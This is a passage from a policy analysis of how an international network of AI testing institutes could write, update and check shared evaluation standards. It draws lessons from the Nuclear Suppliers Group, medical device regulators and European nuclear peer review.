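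Indian officials mostly blamed China, but The Wire reported at the time that several other members had also insisted on the treaty. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, later listed 12 governments that wanted general criteria for such applicants before considering India, including Brazil, Italy, Russia and Switzerland. The list comes from one unnamed source, and Pakistan had an interest in the result. It is still fairly believable because it includes four of the countries that had resisted in 2008 (Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland).

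China still opposed India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2019. The Wire noted that year that since 2016 the Group's statements had repeated much the same line about the "aspects" of participation by states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hibbs (2024) found in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that both countries' applications were still pending. India is not on the 2025–26 list of 48 members.

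A comparison with other groups suggests that China's seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group did a good deal to keep India out. Sood's *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* explains that the 2008 exemption encouraged India to apply to all four main export control groups. India joined the other three between 2016 and 2018, and China belongs to none of them. China's absence may not be the whole explanation, because the NPT is also less central to missiles, chemicals and conventional arms. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group only in 2004, and if it had applied after India, India might have been able to veto its membership.

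The rule protected the link between membership and the NPT, which matters to countries that gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear trade. It also gave six fairly small countries a say in 2008 that they would not have had under majority voting. But it led to ten years of inconclusive discussion, during which a large nuclear state remained outside the group that makes the rules.

The argument about India did not stop the Group's other work. In August 2008, Squassoni (2008) warned that forcing the exemption through could erode the consensus the Group depends on. Yet Tropepi (2026), speaking for the chair, reported that members had agreed on changes to the control lists after the 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries, while the war in Ukraine divided them and India's application remained unresolved. The lists go through a technical group first, which probably helps keep them separate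 from the argument about India. A body for AI could likewise protect its testing methods from political disputes by sending them through a technical group first.

### The arithmetic of consensus

Suppose that each member accepts a proposed text with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The text passes only if all *n* members accept it, so it passes with probability 0.95ⁿ. The table shows this probability for three group sizes, and how it changes if up to two members can stay out without blocking the rest.

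| Members | Probability that nobody objects | Acceptance rate per member needed for an even chance | Probability of passing if up to two may stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.933 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.977 | 0.81 |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.986 | 0.57 |

On this model, even if every member of a group of 48 is very likely to accept a text, the group would fail to agree on it more than nine times in ten. The Nuclear Suppliers Group clearly does better than that with its control lists, so something in the model must be wrong.

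The main error is assuming that members decide independently. Governments read the same text, talk to their allies and often take the same position. If the 48 members decided as six blocs, each with a 0.95 probability of accepting a text, the probability of agreement would be 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. Chairs also avoid putting a text to the plenary until they think it will pass, and members keep changing the wording until the objections are resolved. By the time of the decision, a member's probability of accepting depends on what the others have offered and on who else still objects.

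At the Vienna meeting, the four undecided governments were under pressure from the same source, and each one that gave way left the others more exposed. If each had instead had an independent 50 percent chance of accepting, all four would have accepted about 6 percent of the time. A small country may be willing to object alongside five others but not alone. In 2016 China was prepared to keep objecting, which made it easier for smaller countries to do the same. All members formally have the same veto, but they differ greatly in how long they can keep using it.

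Bargaining makes agreement more likely partly by making the text vaguer. BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and India, issued no joint statement after its foreign ministers met in May 2026, with Iran and the United Arab Emirates on opposite sides of a war. In September its leaders agreed on a 140-paragraph declaration. The Tribune's *BRICS ticks the right boxes* (2026) praises India's diplomacy as host but notes that the text avoids the word "Hormuz", although the crisis in that strait had helped push oil above $100 a barrel. Hussain (2026), in *BRICS found consensus in New Delhi but that also showed its limits*, sees the watered-down wording as a sign that the members have less and less common ground. Vagueness would do more damage to an AI testing standard than to a summit declaration, because diplomats can accept a sentence that each side reads differently, but engineers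 in two countries have to run the same test.

### Ways round a veto

The simplest way to make agreement more likely is to let members opt out. A government that cannot accept a text says so and does not apply it, and the others go ahead. As the table shows, allowing two such members in a group of 48 raises the probability of agreement from 0.09 to 0.57. Opting out works well for a testing method, because eight institutes can still compare results if two others use a different procedure. It works badly for export controls, because the country that opts out can sell what the others have agreed to withhold. Opt-outs would also be of little use for AI if the country that opted out was home to the most important developers.

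Members can also form a subgroup, as they routinely do in the Proliferation Security Initiative, where each operation involves only the governments that choose to take part. Governments sometimes act through a new informal body when an existing organization is deadlocked. The Loop's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* gives the example of the Ramstein Group, which coordinates military aid to Ukraine.

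When some members will not sign a text, the chair can publish it in its own name. India did this as chair of the G20 finance ministers in February 2023, when Russia and China rejected two paragraphs on the war in Ukraine. The document recorded that all other members had agreed to them. A chair's text shows outsiders what most members think, but no government has promised to follow it, and members will be less willing to trust the chair's drafts if it does this often.

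Finally, each member can adopt a rule at home. The nuclear guidelines take effect only through national law, and each government makes its own export licensing decisions, so a member that wants stricter controls can introduce them. An AI safety institute could likewise start using a test as soon as its engineers were satisfied with it and invite others to copy it.

All of these weaken the veto, and so give members less reason to compromise. The six objectors in Vienna won their changes because the United States could not get a Group exemption without their agreement. If it could have gone ahead with the 39 willing governments, the six would probably have got nothing. An AI body could sensibly let willing members go ahead with tests and technical methods, but keep consensus for admitting members, changing the rules and speaking in the group's name.

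### A small group or a broad one for AI

One argument for a small group is that few places build frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules can concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. He notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. His argument assumes that better models will continue to need much more computing power. If developers found a way to train them with much less, a small group would soon be missing important members.

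Informal bodies also tend to be small, averaging 24 members against 37 for formal organizations, and 81 percent have 40 or fewer. Vabulas and Snidal suggest this is because such bodies are mainly for discussion among states that already have similar goals, and a body without staff has trouble coordinating many members. These figures don't show whether smaller bodies work better.

The case for a broad membership is that a country has less reason to apply a standard, or to report when something goes wrong, if it had no part in writing that standard. But a broad membership would change what the body discusses. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group in the preparatory consultations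 to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Helping countries build their own AI expertise is a reasonable aim, but it could easily take up most of the time of a body with two plenaries a year.

It seems better to start with a small group and an open standard. Full members would be governments that can test advanced models, keep developers' information secure and apply the agreed methods at home. NAAIMES is already fairly close to this. Any other government could announce that it follows the published methods, as governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group do with its guidelines. These governments would need some say in changes to the methods. The Group's exemption for India is a useful precedent because it requires the chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, although India has no vote. An AI body could give every government that adopts its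 methods a fixed period to comment on proposed revisions.

### The United States and China in one body

The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI that Tanner and colleagues cite. A body that included both countries would cover about 90 percent of that computing power. If only one joined, developers in the other could ignore the body's standards.

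There is also a theoretical argument for including both established and rising powers. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) argue in *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* that informal bodies are useful while the balance of power is changing, because they let states cooperate without fixing the old balance or the new one in a treaty. Established powers use bodies such as the G7 to defend existing arrangements, and rising powers use bodies such as BRICS to press for change. As the shift continues, both sides have more reason to meet in bodies such as the G20, where established powers offer influence and rising powers accept more responsibility. Regular meetings also help each side judge how far the other wants to change the system.

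Vabulas and Snidal sort the bodies created since 1990 that bear on this shift into three types. About 35 percent include the United States without China, 29 percent include China without the United States, and 35 percent include both, with more of the joint bodies appearing after 2008. They rightly call these data only suggestive, because the categories depend on who belongs to a body, not on what it does. For example, they count the Missile Technology Control Regime as a body in which the United States works with close allies, although Russia is a member. The data show that the United States and China often belong to the same informal bodies, but not that membership makes them cooperate.

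The case against including both the United States and China mainly concerns vetoes and secrecy. Either country could block a text, and the India dispute shows that China, at least, is prepared to do so for a decade. Testing a model for dangerous abilities also produces knowledge that a rival could use, so institutes may share less with one another if both countries take part. Governments are already forming separate groups. By the summer of 2026, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and 29 countries had signed the agreement for a Chinese-led AI organization.

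Belfield proposes starting with allies and adding other countries later. Under this proposal, an international AI agency could grow out of the network of safety institutes, and countries that accepted its rules would get access to advanced chips. Such access is a strong incentive to join, but a group of testing institutes can't offer it. The group would have to attract China with things like shared methods and early news of faults, which have some value but probably wouldn't persuade a government to accept rules it dislikes.

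Starting without China could also make it hard to admit China later. If the founders admit new members by consensus, any one of them could keep China out, and an American administration could do so for reasons unrelated to AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had not settled how much weight the NPT should carry before India applied, so its members ended up arguing about India instead of the rule. The founders of an AI body could avoid this by agreeing on specific entry conditions before they know who will apply, and by requiring consensus to refuse any country that meets them.

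Removing a member is harder than Vabulas and Snidal imply when they describe informal membership as fluid. Their example is Russia, which lost its place in the G8 in 2014. The other seven members could meet without it, but Russia is still in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where decisions need every member's consent.

For these reasons, the two countries should probably not begin in the same group for writing tests. They could still belong to a separate forum with a narrow purpose, such as agreeing on which kinds of AI incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Both would gain from this, and a deadlock there would not delay the testing work.

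## Writing shared standards and keeping them current

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) writes guidance on subjects such as medical software, labeling and cybersecurity. Its twelve full members include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. It has no permanent staff, and the regulator that chairs it each year also supplies the secretariat. Like NAAIMES, the Forum brings together technical officials rather than ministers, so it is a useful comparison for writing a shared AI standard.

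### From proposal to national rule

IMDRF's published procedures (2025) divide the work into seven stages. A management committee, on which every full member sits, decides whether work moves from one stage to the next.

1. Proposal. Any member, or the group that represents manufacturers, can propose a text by setting out its scope, purpose and timetable. If the committee accepts, outsiders may get 30 days to send comments to the working group before it starts.
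2. Drafting. The working group writes a draft and keeps it off the public website. Industry and outside experts can join unless the subject involves confidential information, in which case normally only regulators take part.
3. Clearance. The committee checks that the draft still fits the scope it approved. If it does not, the committee usually sends it back with directions and leaves the rewriting to the working group.
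4. Consultation. The secretariat has the draft posted online, generally for no more than three months, and anyone can comment.
5. Approval. Once the working group agrees that it has dealt with the comments, the committee decides whether to endorse the text.
6. Publication. The chair signs the final version, which then goes on the website.
7. Adoption. Each regulator decides for itself whether and how to apply the text at home.

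The Forum expects a working group to finish within 18 to 24 months and warns that a regulator may need at least another year to apply the result. If members agreed in March 2027 to write a text, it would probably not affect manufacturers before September 2029, and perhaps not before March 2030.

Public consultation takes up a fairly small part of this time. In 2026 IMDRF gave people two months to comment on guidance about manufacturers' suppliers, and FDA's *International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF)* gives 60 to 90 days as the normal period. Most of the time goes on drafting and reconciling comments. Waiting for committee meetings adds some more. The committee meets in person in March and September and online in January and June, and it generally approves new texts in person, so a working group that finishes in April may wait five months for a decision.

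### How far regulators adopt the texts

In September 2026, IMDRF (2026) published each member's own account of which texts it applies. "Full" adoption means a regulator follows all the relevant elements of a text. The table gives a selection.

| Forum text | Year of current edition | Full members that report full adoption, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for reporting harm from devices | 2021 | 10 |
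| Definitions for clinical evidence | 2019 | 10 |
| Principles for good machine learning practice | 2025 | 9 |
| Terms for devices that use machine learning | 2022 | 8 |
| Common data for identifying devices | 2016 | 4 |
| Lists of the software components in a device | 2023 | 3 |
| Production checks for personalized devices | 2023 | 1 |

Age clearly doesn't explain the differences, since nine members had adopted the 2025 text within about a year and a half, while a text from 2016 has four. Definitions and principles do well, perhaps because a regulator can adopt them without making manufacturers change much. It is also easier to claim that one follows a principle than that one follows a production check. The codes for reporting harm are a more convincing success because regulators build them into their forms. Pugh and Loh (2026), in *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance*,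 give the example of Brazil, whose new reporting system requires hospitals to enter one. (The Forum also exchanges reports of incidents, which is a separate activity.)

The United States and China both report full adoption of the two machine learning texts, which shows that their regulators can work from the same technical document on AI. This is only modest evidence about frontier models, because agreeing on what "training data" means in a medical device gives no one a military advantage.

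The Forum's principles for good machine learning practice build on work that the British, American and Canadian regulators did in 2021, according to AgencyIQ, a regulatory news service. In 2024 a Forum working group was updating that work to cover generative AI, and the final text followed in 2025. Having three regulators with relevant expertise do much of the thinking first seems a sensible way to save time, although the shared version still came four years after the original.

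### The network of AI testing bodies

NAAIMES began with less procedure. On 21 November 2024, in San Francisco, officials from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched what the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described as a new phase of cooperation on AI safety. NAAIMES still has the same ten members. The United States was its first chair. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the members chose three subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of large general-purpose models, and risk assessment.

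Swift (2024), in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting*, reported that a key theme was the need for global safety standards, so that developers would not face a patchwork of national rules. The members first took the more practical step of running tests together.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. They used three existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. The first has school mathematics problems, the second has questions about a given passage, and the third covers general knowledge in fourteen languages. According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, technical staff met every week and each team recorded its choices. The first two benchmarks were probably too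 easy to tell good models apart, but the institutes accepted this because they mainly wanted to learn how to run a test jointly.

TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that small differences in method could change the results of model tests. Guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026 helps explain why. Two teams may format a question differently or set a different temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They may also rent the same model from different providers, one of which has compressed it to save money or limits how much text it can read at once. Even at temperature zero, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

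### Testing in ten languages, and testing agents

In their second joint test, the institutes examined whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented the work in Paris in February 2025, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Nine members took part, and the United States is not on the list of participants.

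They chose two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts on five kinds of harm, among them violent crime, breaches of privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Some of the other nine languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Another AI model graded the answers, and staff at the participating institutes then graded them independently in the languages they knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether a different computing set-up would affect the results.

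Both models' safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, though the results were within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. But these figures come from a single run in each language with few human graders, and Vij and colleagues say the results were not their main concern.

The disagreements about grading are more useful to anyone writing a standard, because they show what a bare instruction to "test in the local language" would leave unsettled. Human graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Models answering in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would be impolite, so graders had to decide how indirect a refusal could be and still count. Literal translation could leave English names in a Japanese sentence, so the model received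 an odd mixture of two languages. The institutes discussed such cases during the work and added a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted none of the others.

The third test dealt with agents, AI systems that plan a series of steps and use tools to carry them out. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) lists the same nine members and covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the test, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, and the network published the results to accompany its July meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

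A network without staff can evidently run a joint test if one or two members are willing to lead it. The United States was absent from two of the three tests, but the other members went ahead, and it remained a member throughout. However, the first two tests used models whose developers had already published the weights, so the institutes did not need anyone's permission. Those two tests are weak evidence on whether institutes in ten countries could jointly test a closed model before its release, when the developer would have to trust all of them with it.

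### A name without "safety"

The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government announced afterwards, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the network had taken its present name and that Britain would coordinate it. It explained that the new focus "reflects long-term priorities and pace of AI development" and called public trust vital to the adoption of AI.

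This explains why the network added "measurement" to its name better than it explains why the network dropped "safety". The American position probably contributed to dropping "safety", since the United States had already removed the word from its own institute's name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists what that institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wants from the network: technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. A neutral name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, though neither government's announcement gives this as a reason.

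MLex reported the new name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The obvious criticism is that a body for "measurement" has promised only to measure, so its members can publish excellent methods for years without ever having to say that a model is too dangerous to release. Changes in the network's aims give this worry some support. In 2024 the aims included common approaches to interpreting the results of safety tests, according to Globus Studio's *UK, US, and EU Establish New Institutes for AI Safety*, but the July 2026 guidance puts the interpretation of results outside its scope.

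On the other hand, all three joint tests took place under the old name and were about methods, so the new name describes what the members were already doing. I would not read much into the name alone, but the omission of interpretation matters because someone has to decide what a score means before anyone can act on it.

### What the members have published

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should choose between measuring the best a model can do and measuring what it does in ordinary use. They should check for errors, for example by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately.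 Their headline findings should make sense to non-specialists and include the uncertainty. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

Hardly anyone would object to these points, which must have helped ten members to agree on them within about two months. NIST calls the result a "preliminary consensus". The open questions tell an institute more about where it may run into trouble:

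- whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model
- how flexible a template for reports should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and settings, and not only the model inside it

By the time the members met in Seoul in July 2026, individual institutes had taken on three of these questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what to publish, and France about priorities. Canada proposed being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding material such as test questions on biological weapons. Giving each question to one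 institute produces a first draft with little effort and doesn't commit the other nine.

The network completed its first best-practice document at the time of the Seoul meeting. The document covers automated evaluations of language models, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It is written for third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test models for companies and governments. It builds on a draft by NIST, the American standards agency, and its guidance ranges from choosing a benchmark to finding bugs in a test.

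The most specific advice concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a test only because of how the instructions were worded, so evaluators try different wordings and settings. But if they keep adjusting until the model does well on one set of questions, the final score will be too high. The members advise splitting the questions into separate sets: a handful for exploring and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run.

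Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and an institute uses 4 for exploring, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final run. If the model gets half of the 46 right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 46), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin is about 14 points either way. An institute could follow the advice and still be unable to tell a model that scores 50 percent from one that scores 60. This is a good reason to report the uncertainty and work out beforehand how many questions a test needs, as the members also advise.

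The document does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Several of these topics are central to judging whether a frontier model is safe. The members point readers to other guidance on some of them and plan to cover agents next.

### How to test, and what result is acceptable

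NAAIMES has produced only advice on how to test models. Such advice helps two institutes get comparable scores from the same model, but none of the NAAIMES texts sets a score at which a developer must stop, add a safeguard or tell a government. An example of such a rule would be an agreement among governments that no developer may release a model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of biological weapons tasks until independent testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards.

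A commitment about method falls in between. The July document notes that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A developer could meet that requirement by conducting a test perfectly, even if its model failed the test badly.

Starting with methods is defensible because a limit of 20 percent means little if one institute's way of asking the questions gives 15 percent and another's gives 25. Agreeing on methods also requires less political authority than agreeing on limits, and the officials at these meetings mostly lack that authority. The medical device regulators are in a stronger position because they can make a shared text a condition for selling a product.

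But how much risk to accept is a political choice, so better measurement will not produce a limit by itself and may only make the disagreement clearer. Ministers would have to set the limit, or at least tell their institutes to propose one. Until they do, a developer can release a model whatever the test results and still truthfully say that it follows international best practice on testing.

### Progress between meetings

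The July document came seven months after the San Diego meeting. That was faster than the Forum's 18 to 24 months, but AI models still changed a good deal in that time. METR, an American research organization, provides one rough measure of this change. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need.

If this length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, in the seven months between San Diego and the July document, and by a factor of 8 in a year. Both factors depend heavily on the assumed doubling time.

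| Doubling time | Growth in 7 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5.3 times | 17 times | about 290 times |
| 4 months | 3.4 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 196 days | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |

The first and last figures both come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The shorter fits models since 2024, and the longer fits the whole series since 2019. Later estimates fall between them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

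In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut these estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. At a four-month doubling time, that is only about five weeks of progress, so it makes little difference here. A more serious problem is that METR has too few long tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set, and by then one model had already reached at least 16 hours. The 24-month column is therefore arithmetic and not a forecast. Also, a model that can complete tasks eight times as long does not pose eight times the risk.

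Guidance on testing goes out of date more slowly than models improve. Keeping the final questions separate from the tuning questions will be good practice for any model. Benchmarks, task lengths and the computing power allowed per attempt go out of date much faster. Whole subjects can also become urgent while a group is working on something else. NAAIMES members published their joint test of agents in July 2025, and a year later their guidance still didn't cover agents. If guidance on agents also takes seven months, it will appear in February 2027, 19 months after the joint test. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would by then be about 27 times what it was when the joint test was published.

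### Keeping a text current

The usual remedy is to keep principles in a main text that rarely changes and put everything that ages quickly in annexes. For AI testing, the main text would cover principles such as separating the questions, keeping records and reporting uncertainty, and the annexes would list recommended benchmarks, task lengths and settings. The Forum already does something similar. It reviews most texts about three years after publication, but working groups can set up a separate procedure for lists of terms and codes, and the secretariat can prepare minor corrections without a working group.

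Annexes help only if the members can approve them quickly. The Forum has a useful procedure for information documents, which don't need public consultation. Committee members get four weeks to object, and the secretariat treats silence as consent. If a NAAIMES working group met monthly and used the same procedure, it could revise an annex in about two months. At a four-month doubling time, task length would grow by a factor of 1.4 in that period, compared with 3.4 in seven months. But silence is a weak form of agreement, because an institute with two overworked engineers may miss the deadline and later find that it has approved a test it can't run. The coordinator should probably contact the smaller members before the four weeks are up.

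Expiry dates would force the group to review an annex. The right date depends on how much room the test leaves for improvement. If the longest tasks in an annex are *h* times as long as those current models can complete, and the length models can complete doubles every *d* months, models will catch up after *d* × log₂*h* months. With a four-month doubling time, models would catch up in four months if the tasks are twice as long, and in a year if they are eight times as long. With METR's shortest doubling time, catching up on tasks eight times as long would take about nine months. An annex with tasks that long should therefore expire after nine months, or sooner if institutes find that the best models already complete nearly all of its tasks.

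When decisions require consensus, though, an expiry date gives every member a veto over keeping the annex. That suits an exemption like India's, but one government could use the veto to leave the group with no agreed tests. It would be better to keep the old annex available after it expires, clearly marked as out of date, until the working group replaces it.

Frequent revision also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. Statisticians handle the same problem in price indexes by pricing the old and new baskets of goods for the same period. Institutes could likewise run both versions of a test on the same few models whenever an annex changes. This would add to the cost of each revision, so the group might prefer to replace a quarter of the tasks at a time and keep the rest.

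## Checking whether members apply the standards

The medical device regulators publish which texts they apply, but each one assesses itself. A body without staff can do better through peer review, in which other members examine one member's rules or practice against an agreed standard.

Peer review has five steps. Members agree on a text precise enough that two people looking at the same evidence would usually give the same mark. Each member assesses itself and names its evidence. Officials from other members question the assessment and can ask for a different mark. The group publishes the results. Each member with a gap then gets a deadline for closing it. The self-assessment saves reviewers from having to search a foreign legal system for the right passage. Publication and deadlines are needed because a member can otherwise accept criticism in the meeting and then do nothing.

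### How European nuclear regulators mark one another

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) consists of the heads of the nuclear safety authorities in European countries with nuclear power plants. It is a network of regulators, like NAAIMES, and its members cannot bind their governments. Under the *Terms of Reference of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association* (2023), members decide by consensus, take no instructions from governments and supply the resources for the work themselves.

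Between 2000 and 2002, nine countries tested a method for comparing their reactor safety rules. Seventeen then took part in the full study (WENRA, 2006), which covered 18 issues, such as fire protection and staff training. For each issue, one country drafted a set of "reference levels", which are short statements of what a plant operator must do. Most were drawn from the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires operators to practice the site emergency plan at least once a year, which is easy to check.

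Each country answered whether a published national rule covered every level and whether all its operating plants applied it. An A meant yes, a B meant no but with a difference the country could justify on safety grounds, and a C meant no with a gap to close. Voluntary agreements with the industry did not count as rules, because they might not last if business conditions changed. WENRA also accepted a B only on limited grounds, such as a new rule that would be ready by the end of 2005 or a plant that was already due to close.

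The countries then split into panels of eight or nine, whose membership changed between meetings. Each country presented its assessment on a screen while the others questioned it, and the panel voted if it could not agree. A country whose evidence was too weak had to accept a C until it produced better evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the member under review, which is sensible when the reviewers have little time.

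The panels reviewed every country on every issue, with these results:

| | A: in place | B: justified difference | C: gap to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | 2,703 (55%) | 195 (4%) | 2,049 (41%) |
| Practice at plants | 4,349 (88%) | 291 (6%) | 307 (6%) |

Each row adds up to 4,947 marks, or 291 levels for each of the 17 countries. (Later documents put the number of levels at 284 or 288.) The rules had almost seven times as many gaps as the plants, because operators often did what their regulator wanted even without a published rule. For instance, only about 30 percent of countries formally required the levels on safety policy, but nearly all plants met them.

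The figures for plants are less reliable. Panels could read a regulation for themselves, but they depended on what the national regulator knew from its inspections for information about the plants. WENRA acknowledged that the panels could not check practice at the plants as rigorously as they could check the regulations.

The marking also became stricter during the 18 months of panels. At first the reviewers accepted rules that were broadly similar to a reference level. This was hard to judge consistently, so they began looking for the level's key words in the national text, and the number of Cs rose. Every country then had to recheck its earlier marks. A C could mean that the national text was missing a whole requirement or just one key word, so WENRA warned against using the marks to rank countries.

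### How many gaps they closed

In December 2005 the heads of the regulators committed to bringing their national systems up to the reference levels by 2010. WENRA (2011) found that every country had made progress and the gap had narrowed, but some countries had missed the deadline and needed a few more years to finish their rules.

Countries reported uneven progress. Czech rules had fallen short on 172 of 288 levels, and by the deadline the Czech regulator had published five new safety guides and was preparing eleven more. Belgium had 35 gaps at its plants. It had completed 15 of the resulting actions by the end of 2010 and expected a few of the largest to take until 2015. Germany had started with 90 gaps and was still testing a draft of its new criteria. Finland reported that its plants already met every level, although it was still rewriting its guides.

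No single count shows how many of the 2,049 gaps in national rules the members closed. They revised the levels in 2007 and 2008, partly in response to industry comments, so the later figures measure something different. *Harmonizing Nuclear Safety in Europe* (Pailler, 2015), by the head of WENRA's technical secretariat, gives the best overall figure. It reported that eight countries had implemented all of the 2008 levels and 14 had implemented more than 80 percent. So about half of the original 17 members had finished five years after the deadline.

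That is a respectable result for a voluntary arrangement, and the delay was not entirely the regulators' fault. They had promised new rules that, in many countries, need the approval of the government or parliament.

### The second review

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, WENRA revised its levels again, bringing the total to 342, and set 2017 as the target for putting them into national rules. WENRA's *Peer Review of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) covered the 101 levels that were new or changed. This time reviewers sent written questions in advance, and most countries answered before the meetings, which left more time for the points still in dispute. Each country had an hour for each batch of levels, though many needed longer.

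The reviewers confirmed most of the marks. Countries' totals often fell after the review, but generally not by much. This could mean that the self-assessments were honest, or that countries mark themselves more carefully when they know their colleagues will read the result. The totals alone can't rule out that the reviewers were lenient.

Some of the largest gaps concerned the lessons of Fukushima. In October 2015, only two of the 15 countries given marks had rules that met the level on emergency procedures for accidents affecting a reactor and its spent fuel store at once. According to WENRA, most members had finished or nearly finished putting the levels into their rules by January 2018.

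Two problems in this review would matter for AI. Several levels called for "timely" action, and some countries could not say whether their rules met this because those rules set no deadline. Britain had simply told its inspectors to treat the levels as good practice, which the reviewers accepted as adequate, but they could not give it an A, B or C for each level. AI safety institutes also work under different legal systems, so a marking scheme needs a way to handle a member that meets the standards in an unusual way.

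WENRA has looked beyond countries' written rules only in small samples. WENRA (2023) examined how plants applied ten of the levels and named the countries with unfinished work. Bulgaria and Czechia, for example, were still building equipment to cool molten fuel. But the reviewers worked from national reports and did not verify conditions at the plants. The project took almost six years, which is tolerable for a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI company would have replaced its model several times in that period.

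The latest set of reference levels, from 2020, contains 362 levels. WENRA's *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2026) still relies on countries' own reports because peer review is not finished. A group can evidently keep revising its standards faster than it can check whether members apply them.

### Who did the reviewing

The 2006 study lists 42 participants from the 17 countries, between one and five from each. Most were officials of the national regulators, and some were experts from technical bodies that support those regulators. The work took two and a half years, and according to WENRA it took much more time than the members had expected.

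The burden was uneven in the second review too. In its first round, four of the 16 countries reviewed no other country's written assessment, while Germany reviewed all 15 others. Austria, which has no nuclear power plants in operation, coordinated one of the three groups. A government with no large AI developer could be useful in the same way, since it has no company of its own to protect.

WENRA currently lists one official at the German environment ministry as its technical secretariat, and staff from the British regulator chair two working groups. This arrangement is close to the fixed point of contact that the nuclear exporters use.

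WENRA's members do face some legal pressure. European Union law requires member states to hold a peer review on a nuclear safety topic every six years, and WENRA's Reactor Harmonisation Working Group (RHWG) sets out the procedure: a national assessment, an invitation to the other members to review it, follow-up and publication. The first review, on the aging of plants, began in 2017. Members discussed topics for the third at WENRA's May 2026 meeting in Stockholm, according to the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR, 2026). National regulators still have to find people to carry out the reviews.

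### What permanent staff add

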